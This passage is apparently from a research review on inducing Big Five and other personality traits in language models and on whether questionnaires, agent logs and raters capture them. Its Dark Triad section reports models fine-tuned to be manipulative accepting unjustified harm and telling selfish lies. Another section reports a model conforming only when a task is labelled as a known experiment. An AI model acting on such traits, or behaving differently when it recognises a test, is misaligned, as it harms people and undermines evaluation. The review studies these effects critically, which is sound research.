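The shifts are large in the two Llama models and mostly small in the Qwen models. In Llama 3.1 8B, training changed behavior more than self-report, the reverse of the usual pattern. The Thinking version changed a net two of its 46 questionnaire answers and the Feeling version a net seven, but the share of replies they called unclear differed by 58 percentage points. Prompts changed questionnaire answers much more than training did. In the three models tested, 87 to 96 percent of answers were Feeling answers under a Feeling prompt, compared with 2 to 9 percent under a Thinking prompt.

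On tests of science, reading and arithmetic, 22 of 24 scores changed by less than 1.2 percentage points after training, and the largest fall was 2.25 points. However, the arithmetic scores for Llama 3.2 3B depend on how answers were marked. When any matching number counted as correct, both trained versions scored about 78 percent. When only the last number counted, the Thinking version scored 35 percent and the Feeling version 13 percent. The lower scores may only mean that the models kept writing after they reached the answer, but the training evidently changed more than their preferences. The Qwen models scored only 12 to 16 percent on arithmetic before training, so that test could hardly have detected a loss.

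The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B chose the riskier lottery in 70 percent of problems, but this may reflect a habit of answering B rather than a taste for risk. It chose the lottery labeled B in 91.5 percent of problems, compared with 58 percent for the original model and 38 percent for the Thinking version. Always choosing B would have changed its answer in only 8.5 percent of problems, and so would have meant taking the riskier lottery in 61 to 78 percent of all problems.

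The same habit could explain the results for the gambling machines. The model had seen one result from machine A and three from machine B, so if the labels stayed fixed, a growing preference for B would look like avoidance of the unknown. Swapping the labels in half the problems would separate the two explanations.

**Interpretation and information-seeking.** For indirect replies and film recommendations, the model answered with words such as "unclear" or "accept", so a habit of choosing a particular letter can't explain the results. The Feeling versions favored noncommittal answers on these tasks and on stocks, where the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B chose to hold in 92 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for the original.

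Traits other than Feeling also produced this reluctance when Liu and colleagues trained three of the models on the remaining Myers-Briggs scales. Versions trained to be introverted, to be intuitive or to prefer keeping their options open called more replies unclear and asked for more information than their opposites did. The introverted Llama 3.2 3B asked for more information about the film in 90 percent of cases, and the extraverted one did so in 18 percent. People who like to keep their options open might well behave this way, but introverts have no obvious reason to. In the study of conversational information-seeking described earlier, extraversion had no clear effect on how many questions people asked.

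One possible explanation is that the replies for one type on each scale use more tentative language, and the models learned to be tentative from them. A researcher could test this by training another version on hedged and definite replies to questions unrelated to personality. If that version also started answering "unclear", the effect would come from the style of the training text.

### Do the shifts match human findings?

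Liu and colleagues did not compare the shifts with the behavior of Thinking and Feeling people, so their results establish that the versions differ from each other, but not that they differ as people do.

In a rough comparison with people, Feeling training does not seem to make a model behave more like an agreeable person. The original Llama 3.2 3B interpreted 59 percent of indirect replies correctly, the Thinking version 71 percent and the Feeling version 24 percent. Nettle and Liddle found that more agreeable people tend to be better at working out what others think, so if Feeling training made a model more like them, it should understand indirect replies at least as well as the original.

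In negotiations of up to three rounds that opened with a low offer, the Feeling version of Qwen2.5 3B walked away 48 percent of the time. The original walked away 7 percent of the time, and the Thinking version almost never did. This is another mismatch with human behavior, since agreeable people are slightly more willing than others to accept a poor offer in the ultimatum game. It is a less clear one, because walking away could also be a way of avoiding conflict. The other three models almost never walked away.

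These results come from one training run per version. The statistical tests account for chance differences between test questions, but a second run on the same data might produce a model that behaves somewhat differently.

### How well training survives an opposing prompt

Liu and colleagues tested whether a prompt for the opposite personality would cancel the effects of training, in which case training would add little to what a prompt can do. They gave each trained version such a prompt and counted an effect as "retained" if the version still differed from the original in the same direction as before. This was true in 102 of 138 comparisons (74 percent).

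This count includes cases in which nothing moved. For example, both Llama models always chose an earlier payment over a later one, whatever their training or prompt, which added four retained effects. Judging by the published percentages, about 26 of the 102 cases involve zero change like this. Without them, the share falls to 68 percent.

The count also compares a prompted model with an unprompted one. A fairer comparison gives the original model the same prompt. Without a prompt, Feeling training reduced how often Llama 3.2 3B chose the less familiar machine by 43 percentage points. When both models had a Thinking prompt, the difference was 12 points. For the riskier lottery, the difference fell from 15 points to 1.5.

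By this fairer measure, however, trained and original models given the same opposing prompt still differed in the same direction as before in 41 of 42 comparisons on the interpretation tasks, which included judging whether financial news was positive. A prompt can therefore hide much of what training has done without removing it, so developers should not rely on one to undo a trained trait.

### Dark Triad training

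In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave some of the same tests to models and people, which took the comparison further than SPACE did. The Dark Triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others strategically). All three involve low agreeableness, one of the Big Five traits.

The training data were personality questionnaires. Each example asked how the model would respond to one item and gave the answer that best fit the trait, either strong agreement or strong disagreement. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items. The researchers trained eight versions of each of seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B: one for each trait, one for all three together, and one for the opposite of each of these four.

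Two of the outcome measures were also questionnaires, one on the Dark Triad and one on empathy. They share no items with the training data, but their items are similar in meaning, so the results show only that the models' self-descriptions generalized. They did not generalize very precisely, since every kind of dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism. Even the narcissistic versions scored 3.81 out of 5 on Machiavellianism, compared with 3.69 on narcissism.

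The other measures were choices. Models judged 20 moral dilemmas. Causing harm would produce a better outcome overall in half of them and had no good justification in the rest. Models also decided whether to lie to another player for money, and whether to tell the truth when it would help that player at little or no cost to themselves. The last column of the table gives the scores expected from random answers.

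| Choice | Original models | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts harm for a better outcome | 50% | 71% | 68% | 71% | 50% |
| Accepts unjustified harm | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.5 |
| Helpful truths, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 | 1.5 |

Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models followed instructions less well because they had overfitted to very short answers. In three of the four rows, the models moved toward random answers, so part of the change could be due to lost ability. Lost ability can't explain the first row, where the models moved from 50 percent to about 70. A habit of saying yes might explain it, although the researchers balanced agreement and disagreement in the training data to guard against this. Training another version on 36 harmless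 items in the same format, such as items about food or travel, would show how much the format contributed.

The human comparison supports a general link between dark traits and accepting harm, but not the more specific parallels the researchers draw. One of these is that lying was one of the measures that predicted narcissism in 277 people, and the narcissistic language models also lied most. But the statistical model for narcissism predicted new people's scores worse than guessing the average (cross-validated R² = -.09). The narcissistic language models also told only 0.09 more lies on average than the psychopathic ones, a difference well within chance for 35 test runs of each.

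These choices are also hypothetical, so the study is reasonable evidence that training on a few dozen questionnaire answers can change a model's stated choices, but weaker evidence about how the model would act when given a task.

### Training on people's essays

*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) has no behavioral measure. The researchers fine-tuned five models on essays by people whose Big Five scores were known, then gave the models a Big Five questionnaire. The essays are loosely written and cover whatever was on the writer's mind, such as wanting to move out of a parent's house.

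Training reduced the variance of the models' answers by about 15 to 33 percent, which Rajput and colleagues interpret as greater reliability. But they calculated the variance over 32 personality profiles, one for each combination of high and low on the five traits. If that variance includes differences between profiles, the reduction could mean that the models had become worse at distinguishing the profiles.

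The models did not acquire the intended profiles. The best of the trained versions matched all five traits for only three of the 32 profiles, and Gemma 7B matched as many before training. Random guessing would match one on average. The models failed even though the test prompts stated the target profile, for example by telling the model to answer as if it were "positive in openness". Persona prompts usually have a large effect on questionnaire scores, so the failure may be partly due to the use of small, older models or to the test's design.

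Rajput and colleagues argue that success on single traits has made earlier work look better than it is. A model that gets each of the five traits right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, will match a full profile only 8 percent of the time (.60⁵). At 80 percent accuracy per trait, the figure is 33 percent.

Matching all five traits is a demanding standard, though, and not always the relevant one. A developer who wants a more conscientious model needs conscientiousness to rise and the other traits to stay roughly where they were. No questionnaire can show whether the model then works more carefully, even if its scores match on all five traits.

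### Which claims the experiments support

The table uses the three claims from the start of the report: that a model describes itself differently, writes differently or chooses differently. None of these studies trained a Big Five trait into a model, with neutral training text as a control, and then tested the model's choices against human findings.

| Study | Method | Self-description | Writing | Choice |
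|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zakazov and colleagues | Persona prompts | Supported | Supported by the obedience stories | Supported, but only one of four results clearly matches people |
| Yeh and colleagues | Two contrasting prompts | Supported | Not tested for these traits | Supported for sharing, with HEXACO traits |
| *From Representations to Behaviors* | Steering one feature | Not tested | Supported by open-ended answers | Supported for advice; other results concern ability |
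| BIG5-CHAT | Training on dialogues | Supported | Likely, given the training data | Not tested; the reasoning tests measure ability |
| Liu and colleagues | Preference training | Supported, weakly in some models | Not tested separately | Supported mainly in the Llama models, with no match to people established |
| Lulla and colleagues | Training on questionnaire answers | Supported | Not tested | Partly supported, for hypothetical choices |
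| Rajput and colleagues | Training on essays | Not supported | Not tested | Not tested |

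## Traits inferred from observing models at work and in conversation

Psychologists can learn about people by recording their ordinary days, without testing them. Researchers can now do the same with AI agents, models that work through a task in steps by running commands, searching or using other software. An agent's software can log every step, whereas recordings of people cover only a small part of their lives.

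Records of models at work and in conversation can reveal habits that no one thought to test, because the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which behaviors matter. They also contain no personality questions for the model to recognize and answer in a flattering way.

### From 345,667 runs to 79 features

For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 runs that other groups had published from 21 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The tasks include programming, research questions and office work, and were designed to measure ability rather than personality.

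The researchers removed runs by specialized versions of models and runs too short to analyze. They kept only models that had done at least two types of task, then took at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). This left 27,803 runs by 80 models.

Each run has 318 calculated features, 211 of which describe actions. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, read nearly 950,000 steps and sorted up to three phrases from each into ten categories, such as planning, reasoning and executing. One feature is the share of phrases that express planning, and another is how often a planning step follows a step that evaluates a result. The other 107 features are mostly word counts from a newer version of LIWC, calculated after code and file names were removed from the text.

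Any model writes differently when it repairs software than when it answers a customer, so the researchers subtracted the average effects of the task and the harness. They then applied three filters:

- **Stable within a task.** They split each model's runs on a task into two random halves and checked that the halves gave similar averages (a reliability of at least .70). Of the 318 features, 179 passed.
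- **Consistent across tasks.** Models that scored high on one kind of task had to tend to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least .30. This left 118.
- **Different between models.** Differences between models had to account for at least 10 percent of the remaining variation between runs. This left 79.

The second filter tests whether a model's habits carry over from one task to another, much as Mischel asked whether people behave consistently across situations. About a third of the habits that were stable within tasks did not carry over. The third filter is lenient, since a feature can pass with up to 90 percent of its variation between runs of the same model. The use of "we" passed easily, with 49 percent of its variation between models and a correlation of .71 across tasks.

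### Six factors and what their names hide

Many of the 79 features are correlated, and researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying scores, called factors, that would explain the correlations. If models that often write "we" also tend to write "please", a single score can summarize both habits. Each feature has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the feature follows that factor. Polite words have a loading of .83 on one factor and "we" has .79, so that factor alone implies a correlation of .83 × .79, or .66, between them. Factor analysis doesn't provide names for the factors, so the researchers choose them after looking at which features have high loadings.

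The action features produced two factors (planful and deliberate), and the language features produced four. Zhao and colleagues matched four of the six factors to a Big Five trait.

| Factor | What raises the score | High-scoring models | Low-scoring models | Matched trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Saying what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini | Conscientiousness |
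| Deliberate | Analyzing what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano | Conscientiousness |
| Talkative | Full sentences with many articles and pronouns | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex | None |
| Responsible | "We", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus | Agreeableness |
| Energetic | Phrases such as "let me check" and "Great, I can see" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 | Extraversion |
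| Absolutist | "Not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6, MiniMax M2.1 | None |

To check that no single kind of task had produced the factors, the researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time. Five factors reappeared in similar form every time. The absolutist factor changed a lot without the software engineering tasks and disappeared without the dialogue tasks.

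Claude Opus 4.5 seems to appear twice in the published scores under slightly different names, which provides an accidental retest. Its two sets of scores differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five factors, while two models picked at random would differ by about 1.1 on average. On the absolutist factor, the two sets differ by 3.0, which is another reason to doubt that factor.

The factor names can be misleading. "Talkative" is scored from percentages of words, so a model that writes 50 words can score as high as one that writes 5,000. Models with low scores write terse notes full of numbers and technical terms. The factor also doesn't match openness, because people who are more open use more articles and more long words, while in models articles raise the "Talkative" score and long words lower it.

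The label "energetic" is also debatable. LIWC's category of curiosity words loads highest on the factor (.86), well above positive emotion (.60). Had the researchers named the factor "inquisitive", they would probably have compared it with openness instead of extraversion.

"Planful" measures whether a model states its plans, so a model that plans without writing anything down scores low. OpenAI generally doesn't release its models' raw reasoning, which may be one reason almost all of them score below average.

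The action labels are also uncertain. When a person labeled 56 of the same steps, the agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was weak (a Cohen's kappa of .30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). GPT-OSS-120B labeled 22 of the steps as planning, and the person labeled 11. If GPT-OSS-120B mislabels a certain phrase as planning, every model that uses the phrase often will seem to plan more than it does. Unlike random mistakes, this error would not cancel out over thousands of steps.

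### How far the factors agree with self-reports

Zhao and colleagues compared the factors with models' scores on a Big Five questionnaire. No matched pair had a correlation larger than .20 in either direction. The correlation was .07 between energetic and extraversion (p = .58), .12 between planful and conscientiousness (p = .34), and -.20 between responsible and agreeableness (p = .11), although the match predicts a positive correlation. The researchers conclude that the personality a model reports is largely unrelated to the one it shows, and they contrast this with a correlation of about .30 in people.

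The small sample makes this evidence less decisive. The three correlations and their p-values imply that about 65 of the 80 models had questionnaire scores. With 65 models, the 95 percent confidence interval around .07 runs from -.18 to .31, which includes both zero and the human figure. A study of this size has about a two in three chance of detecting a true correlation of .30, and about a one in three chance of detecting one of .20.

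The .30 figure may also be the wrong comparison. It describes single behaviors, whereas each model's scores average about 350 runs, and averaging should raise the correlation. In the earlier example, combining 20 acts raised the correlation from .15 to .39, and .39 is outside the interval. But the energetic factor consists of word counts. In people, even the best word category for each trait correlates with self-reports at only .08 to .14, so .07 would not be unusual.

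The result for agreeableness is harder to reconcile with the human pattern, because its interval runs from about -.42 to .05. A difference between generations of models could explain it. Newer models score much lower on the responsible factor, which correlates at -.68 with release date. If newer models also describe themselves as more agreeable, the two scores will correlate negatively even if they are unrelated among models of the same age.

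### Why records can't show where a trait came from

Planful models succeed at more tasks (.38), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly helps. But newer models are both more planful (.42) and more capable in other ways, so release date could explain the link instead. Politer wording is associated with less success (-.31), but probably doesn't cause it.

The origin of a trait is just as hard to identify. In the records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 states its plans more than other models do across many tasks, but the records don't show whether its developer trained it to do so, whether it learned the habit from programmers' notes, or whether training that rewarded finished tasks happened to favor it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this last kind of training explains why newer models write more tersely, but models of different ages differ in many other ways.

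Separating these causes requires a training experiment like those described earlier. A developer could give the same ordinary work to a conscientious version of a model and a neutral one, then apply this analysis to the records.

### People's impressions of chatbots

People who talk to a chatbot can also serve as informants about its personality. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) created 500 chatbots with different personality designs and compared each one's questionnaire answers with the personality people perceived while talking to it. The correlations were weak, and the questionnaire answers were also only weakly related to how good people found the interaction.

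Some of this weakness may come from the ratings, since one person's impression of one conversation is a noisy measure. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) cites research on people which found that ratings by others often predicted academic and job performance better than self-ratings did, and that several raters predicted it better than one. A chatbot study would also benefit from several raters for each chatbot.

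But adding raters won't remove an error they all share. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), participants read a conversation with either an agreeable or a less agreeable chatbot. They rated the agreeable one as more conscientious (5.50 compared with 4.33), more emotionally stable (5.39 compared with 3.33) and more intelligent. This could be a halo effect, in which one attractive quality improves people's opinion of the others. The agreeable chatbot's replies may also have been calmer and more careful. Either way, if a developer trains a model to be agreeable, higher ratings for conscientiousness aren't evidence that it works more carefully.

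Researchers often use another model as the observer because it costs less than using human raters. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found an average correlation of .51 between model and human ratings. But the models' ratings of verbosity were much more closely related to word count, with a correlation of .87, compared with .44 for the human ratings.

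Model judges also agreed more than people did with models' self-reports on responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Self-reports correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The difference is barely significant (p = .04) and appeared on one of five traits, so it could be chance. If it is real, a developer who relied on model judges would trust the questionnaire too much.

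Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, or how readily a model refuses or hedges. People and judges agreed on this trait more than on any other (.63), so it was visible in the replies, but self-reports correlated at -.14 with people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports placed it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above.

### Questionnaires compared with ordinary replies

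Song and colleagues ranked models' traits by how likely the models were to produce certain replies to everyday questions. They also checked whether each model was consistent, since an agreeable model should favor agreeable replies to many different questions.

On the 44-item Big Five questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained an average of 49 percent of the variation in a model's item scores. For the models' replies, it explained no more of the variation than random labels would.

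The researchers asked seven models whether a given item measured a given trait and scored their accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The average was .83 for the questionnaire and .09 for the replies, including those linked to personal values. It is much easier to see that "has a forgiving nature" is about agreeableness than to see this in a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. With the reworded items mentioned earlier, the 49 percent fell to 24 percent. In one item, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

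This is good evidence that obvious wording makes self-reports look more consistent, but weaker evidence that the models' replies have no consistent personality. The probability of an exact reply depends heavily on its length and phrasing, which could hide a small effect of personality. The gap between the two methods remained after a correction for length, but phrasing is harder to correct for.

The models also didn't write these replies. When the researchers mixed the five prepared replies to a question with ten of the model's own, the most probable prepared reply typically ranked fourth of the 15. The model might therefore plausibly produce that reply, though not necessarily as its usual answer.

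Persona prompts also affected models' answers to a 40-item values questionnaire differently from their replies. Song and colleagues told models to play, for example, an older or a left-wing person, then compared the resulting shift in personal values with survey data on real groups. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two shifts have the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged .60 for the questionnaire and -.03 for the replies. The survey had no Big Five data, so Big Five personas might behave differently.

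### Whether assigned traits last through long conversations

Most tests of a persona prompt take place at the start of a conversation, but people may work with a model for hours. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some dialogues and asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, in others.

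At ten points in each dialogue, the researchers interviewed the model about its Big Five traits, and another model scored the answers. The scores shifted away from the character's known traits and toward those of the same model without a persona. They shifted faster when the user asked for ordinary help. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters from the ordinary assistant had fallen by 41 percent.

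The dialogues fitted within the models' input limits, so the persona prompt was still in the input. The researchers suggest that later messages dilute its influence. Larger models kept their characters better but still drifted. The dialogues were longer than 99.99 percent of those in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, so few users would see the full effect. The characters also have famous ways of speaking, and a model could lose a catchphrase without becoming less conscientious.

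A model can also keep reporting a trait at the same level while showing it less. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms and talk for 18 turns with a neutral partner. Between turns 6 and 18, self-reports for the high-symptom characters rose by 0.2 points on a 36-point scale, while ratings by model observers fell by 3.5. Observer ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeating the questionnaire late in the conversation would not have revealed this decline.

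In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), observers' ratings of ADHD characters fell during unscripted conversations but not during scripted ones. The topic of conversation might explain part of the fall, since a character who is talking about something else has fewer chances to mention symptoms such as losing their keys. Self-reports can also change. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), four of five models reported more severe symptoms as the conversation went on.

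Conversation can also change a model that has no assigned persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three models and found that it moved away from the usual assistant pattern most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but stayed close to it in conversations about coding. Practical work therefore seems to keep a model near its usual assistant manner, which fits the finding that models dropped an assigned persona faster when users asked for ordinary help.

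These studies of assigned traits all used persona prompts. A fine-tuned trait may last longer because it doesn't depend on a prompt that later messages can dilute, but practical work could still bring back the model's earlier assistant behavior. A developer could test this by giving the fine-tuned model and a neutral control the same behavioral task at the start of a conversation and again after 10 and 50 rounds of ordinary work.

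## Why a human criterion proves less about a model

Extraverts spend more time on the phone than introverts do, so we can infer a little about someone's extraversion from their phone calls. Every test that uses such a behavior to measure a model's personality assumes that the behavior and the trait are linked in models too. Six differences between people and models make this assumption doubtful for any trait or task.

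### What counts as an individual

Human studies correlate traits with behavior across different people, whereas studies of models compare runs of one model under different sampling settings, one model playing many characters, or a few dozen models that are often related.

A correlation across people doesn't have to hold within any one of them. Fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practiced more, yet any typist who speeds up will probably make more mistakes. Changing a model's temperature is more like hurrying one typist than comparing several. If the change doesn't reproduce a correlation found across people, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the trait.

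Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, asked whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary or a population from which each prompt draws a different member, and found that researchers don't agree. They also found that when the models weren't given characters to play, their answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. Assigning characters adds variation, but it comes from what the researcher wrote in the prompts.

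Comparing different models avoids that problem, but there are not many to compare. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Even that estimate assumes the models are independent, but four of the study's 17 developers supplied several models each, and models from the same developer share training data and methods.

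A developer with one product doesn't need a population of models to make a claim about that particular model, because comparing it before and after training is enough. But a claim about what the training does in general needs more than one copy, since a second training run might have a different effect. The control is to train a dozen or so copies, from different starting models and with different random seeds, and to analyze one score per copy.

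### Whether the items form the same five traits

A questionnaire averages its extraversion items because people's answers to them rise and fall together. If a model's answers don't, the average may not measure any single tendency, and there is no reason to expect it to predict extraverted behavior. Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the requirement that people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

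Sühr and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All three tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. After the researchers reversed the scores of the opposite items, those scores differed from the scores of the ordinary items by 0.6 points on a five-point scale for GPT-4 and by 1.5 for the other two. The average gap for about a million people was close to zero. The models also completed the BFI-2 as 100 different characters. People's answers to that questionnaire fall into five clear groups of items, but none of the models' answers did.

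These models are old, and Serapio-García and colleagues found stronger signs of the structure in larger and instruction-tuned models. When they derived factors from the models' own answers, scores on those factors correlated strongly with the ordinary trait scores. They still recommended developing new tests with items designed for models.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and a set of risk-taking scales and tasks. They describe each answer as

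x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and k is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. The last term, b, is a habit of choosing high or low numbers whatever the item says. If F is the average raw answer to ordinary items and R the average raw answer to reversed items, then

θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose training raises a model's F for extraversion from 3.2 to 4.4 and its R from 3.0 to 4.0. Its trait score θ rises only from 3.1 to 3.2, while b rises from 0.1 to 1.2, so the model has mainly learned to choose high numbers. A questionnaire without reversed items would have shown a rise of 1.2 points in extraversion.

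In 20,993 people, F and R correlated negatively, from -.69 to -.82 depending on the trait, because people who agree with one kind of item disagree with the other. Across the 56 models, F and R correlated positively, from .61 to .81. The share of variation that comes from the response habit is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between F and R, so it is 81 to 90 percent for models and 9 to 16 percent for people.

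A model can habitually pick the option labeled B, so replacing the questionnaire with choices doesn't solve the problem. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks that differed in how evenly they balanced ordinary and reversed items. Models answered less consistently when the balance was better (r = -.95), and the same correlation was weaker in people (r = -.41).

However, these were ordinary assistants, which may all have similar levels of each trait because their developers had similar aims. When the trait hardly varies, even modest response habits will account for most of the remaining variation. Trait fine-tuning deliberately varies the trait, so response habits could account for a much smaller share among copies trained in opposite directions. Controlling for these habits takes little work in any case. The researcher balances the items and the order of the options, and reports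 the results for each half separately.

### Nothing to lose

A model loses nothing by writing that it would go to a party or share $100, so its choice may not reflect a preference strong enough to outweigh a loss.

Thielmann and colleagues found that the Big Five predict people's imaginary choices about as well as paid ones, which offers some reassurance about testing models with imaginary choices. But their participants knew from experience what money is worth and could imagine losing it, so the finding doesn't show whether a model gives any weight to a cost it has only read about.

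In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had 12 open-weight models play one version of the ultimatum game in which a responder who refused an offer received 40 points anyway. A player who wants the most points should therefore refuse anything below 40. Each model faced the same schedule of offers from 10 to 50 points. The only model trained for reasoning was also the only one to set its acceptance threshold where the payoffs required. Two others moved theirs part of the way there, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold.

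All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and larger ones may do better. But if a model's choices don't vary with the costs in a task, they can't show the strength of its preferences.

Researchers can meet this objection by making the behavior use up steps the model needs for its task. Suppose a model has ten steps to write a report, and messaging a colleague uses none, one or three of them. If an extraverted model messages the colleague equally often in all three conditions, it probably has a fixed habit. If it does so less often as messaging uses more steps, but always more often than a neutral model in the same condition, the result looks much more like a preference.

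### Playing the expected part

A model may act like an extravert because the task is clearly a test of extraversion and the model has read a great deal about how extraverts behave. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how strong such an effect can be, using Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the original experiment, a participant judges which of three lines matches another after several actors all give the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group.

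Bose had models do the task after five scripted participants had answered wrongly. GPT-OSS-120B never conformed when the prompt described it as a routine group task, but conformed in 83 percent of trials when the prompt called it a replication of the Asch experiment. In some replies, the model gave the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either description.

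GPT-OSS-120B may have recognized the experiment and produced the famous result, or it may have treated the word "conformity" as an instruction. Bose doesn't claim to know which. Either way, a researcher who used only the labeled version would have concluded that the model was conformist, even though it didn't conform in the unlabeled version.

Ordinary assistant training may encourage this kind of performance on questionnaires. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a questionnaire about personal values. The value an item measures explained 42 percent of the variation before tuning and 61 percent after. When the researchers reworded the items to hide the value, the share stayed at 45 percent. They found no consistent pattern of this kind for the Big Five.

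A good reply to this objection is that a developer who wants an extraverted assistant may be content with one that plays an extravert, as long as it does so all the time. An actor who stayed in character all year would make as many phone calls as a real extravert. The objection applies only when the model's act depends on signs that it is being tested.

A researcher can test whether labeling a task as a personality study changes the model's behavior by running each task once with that label and once as ordinary work. Only the ordinary version should count as evidence of the trait. A third version, falsely labeled as, say, a memory study, would show whether the model follows whatever description it gets.

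### Tasks the model has already read about

The classic tasks and their results appear in textbooks, articles and websites, so they are very probably in training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall items, score them and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

Bose's experiment also had an unfamiliar version that replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols. With an agreeable persona and the Asch label, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46 percent of trials with lines but only 4 percent with symbols. Its conformity evidently depended on the textbook version. GPT-OSS-120B's conformity fell much less under the same conditions, from 97 to 86 percent.

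Other evidence suggests that contamination often matters less than one might fear. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) paraphrased or anonymized the materials of two published studies and gave them to four models. The models' agreement with the original participants changed by at most 5.2 percentage points. In a separate check, two models usually recognized the trust game but did not behave as its participants had, while GPT-OSS-120B reproduced another study without recognizing it.

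So knowing about an experiment doesn't automatically lead a model to repeat the result. But two studies are a small sample, and paraphrasing a task keeps its structure, which a model might still recognize. A stricter control is to change the task so that the remembered answer is wrong, as Bin Tareaf did by paying responders to refuse. He also changed a repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always paid more. Outside the game, he asked the models whether they could name the experiment.

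A new task can prevent a model from using what it memorized about a particular study. The task also needs to hide its purpose, because the model could still use the general knowledge that extraverts like company.

### Training text that contains the answers

The examples used to fine-tune a model for a trait may include the behavior later used to test for it. If 300 of 5,000 extraverted training dialogues show someone inviting a colleague to talk, a model that messages a colleague in the test may only be imitating those dialogues.

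Persona prompts can also describe the behavior being tested. The prompt for Bose's agreeable persona included the words "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", and one of the tests was whether the model would go along with a group. Bose therefore treats the results as the effect of an instruction rather than evidence of a trait.

People also learn sociability from examples, and nobody concludes that their extraversion isn't real. The important question is how far the learning generalizes. If a model trained only on party invitations also consults colleagues at work, it has learned something more general than its examples. Messaging a colleague is weaker evidence of this if the model was trained on hundreds of such messages.

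To test whether a model is only imitating its training text, a developer can choose the test behaviors before writing that text, then remove every example of them from it. If the model is already trained, the developer can retrain it without those examples. Suppose the first version messages colleagues 25 percentage points more often than a neutral model. If the difference falls to 3 points after retraining, the effect was almost entirely imitation, but if it falls to 18, most of it generalized from the rest of the text. Rewording the test, for example by moving it from a bank to a hospital, is not enough, because messaging a colleague is the same behavior in both.

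### Does the cause of a tendency matter?

Someone choosing a model for a help desk wants to know whether it will bring in a colleague when a customer needs one. If the model does so reliably in many situations, and its past choices predict its future ones, it may not matter whether the tendency resembles a human trait or came from imitating a novel.

Meyer and colleagues use a similar standard, under which a profile describes a model if it recurs across different items, framings and tasks. The standard doesn't require feelings, a human kind of upbringing or the five human factors.

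Some model behavior is stable enough to predict from past behavior alone. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports that a model's behavior in one session correlated with its behavior in another at .98 for the implicit bias task, .45 for honesty and .41 for the card game. Anyone who had seen a model sort words in the implicit bias task once could predict how it would sort them the next time, without knowing why.

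This is a strong reply to objections about origin, because a tendency learned by imitation is still a tendency if it is stable and general. But anyone who takes this position can't use the human research to predict a model's other behavior. In people, a high extraversion score justifies modest expectations about talking, affection and gossip because researchers have measured all of them. If a model's extraversion is only whatever its tests have found, each further behavior needs its own test.

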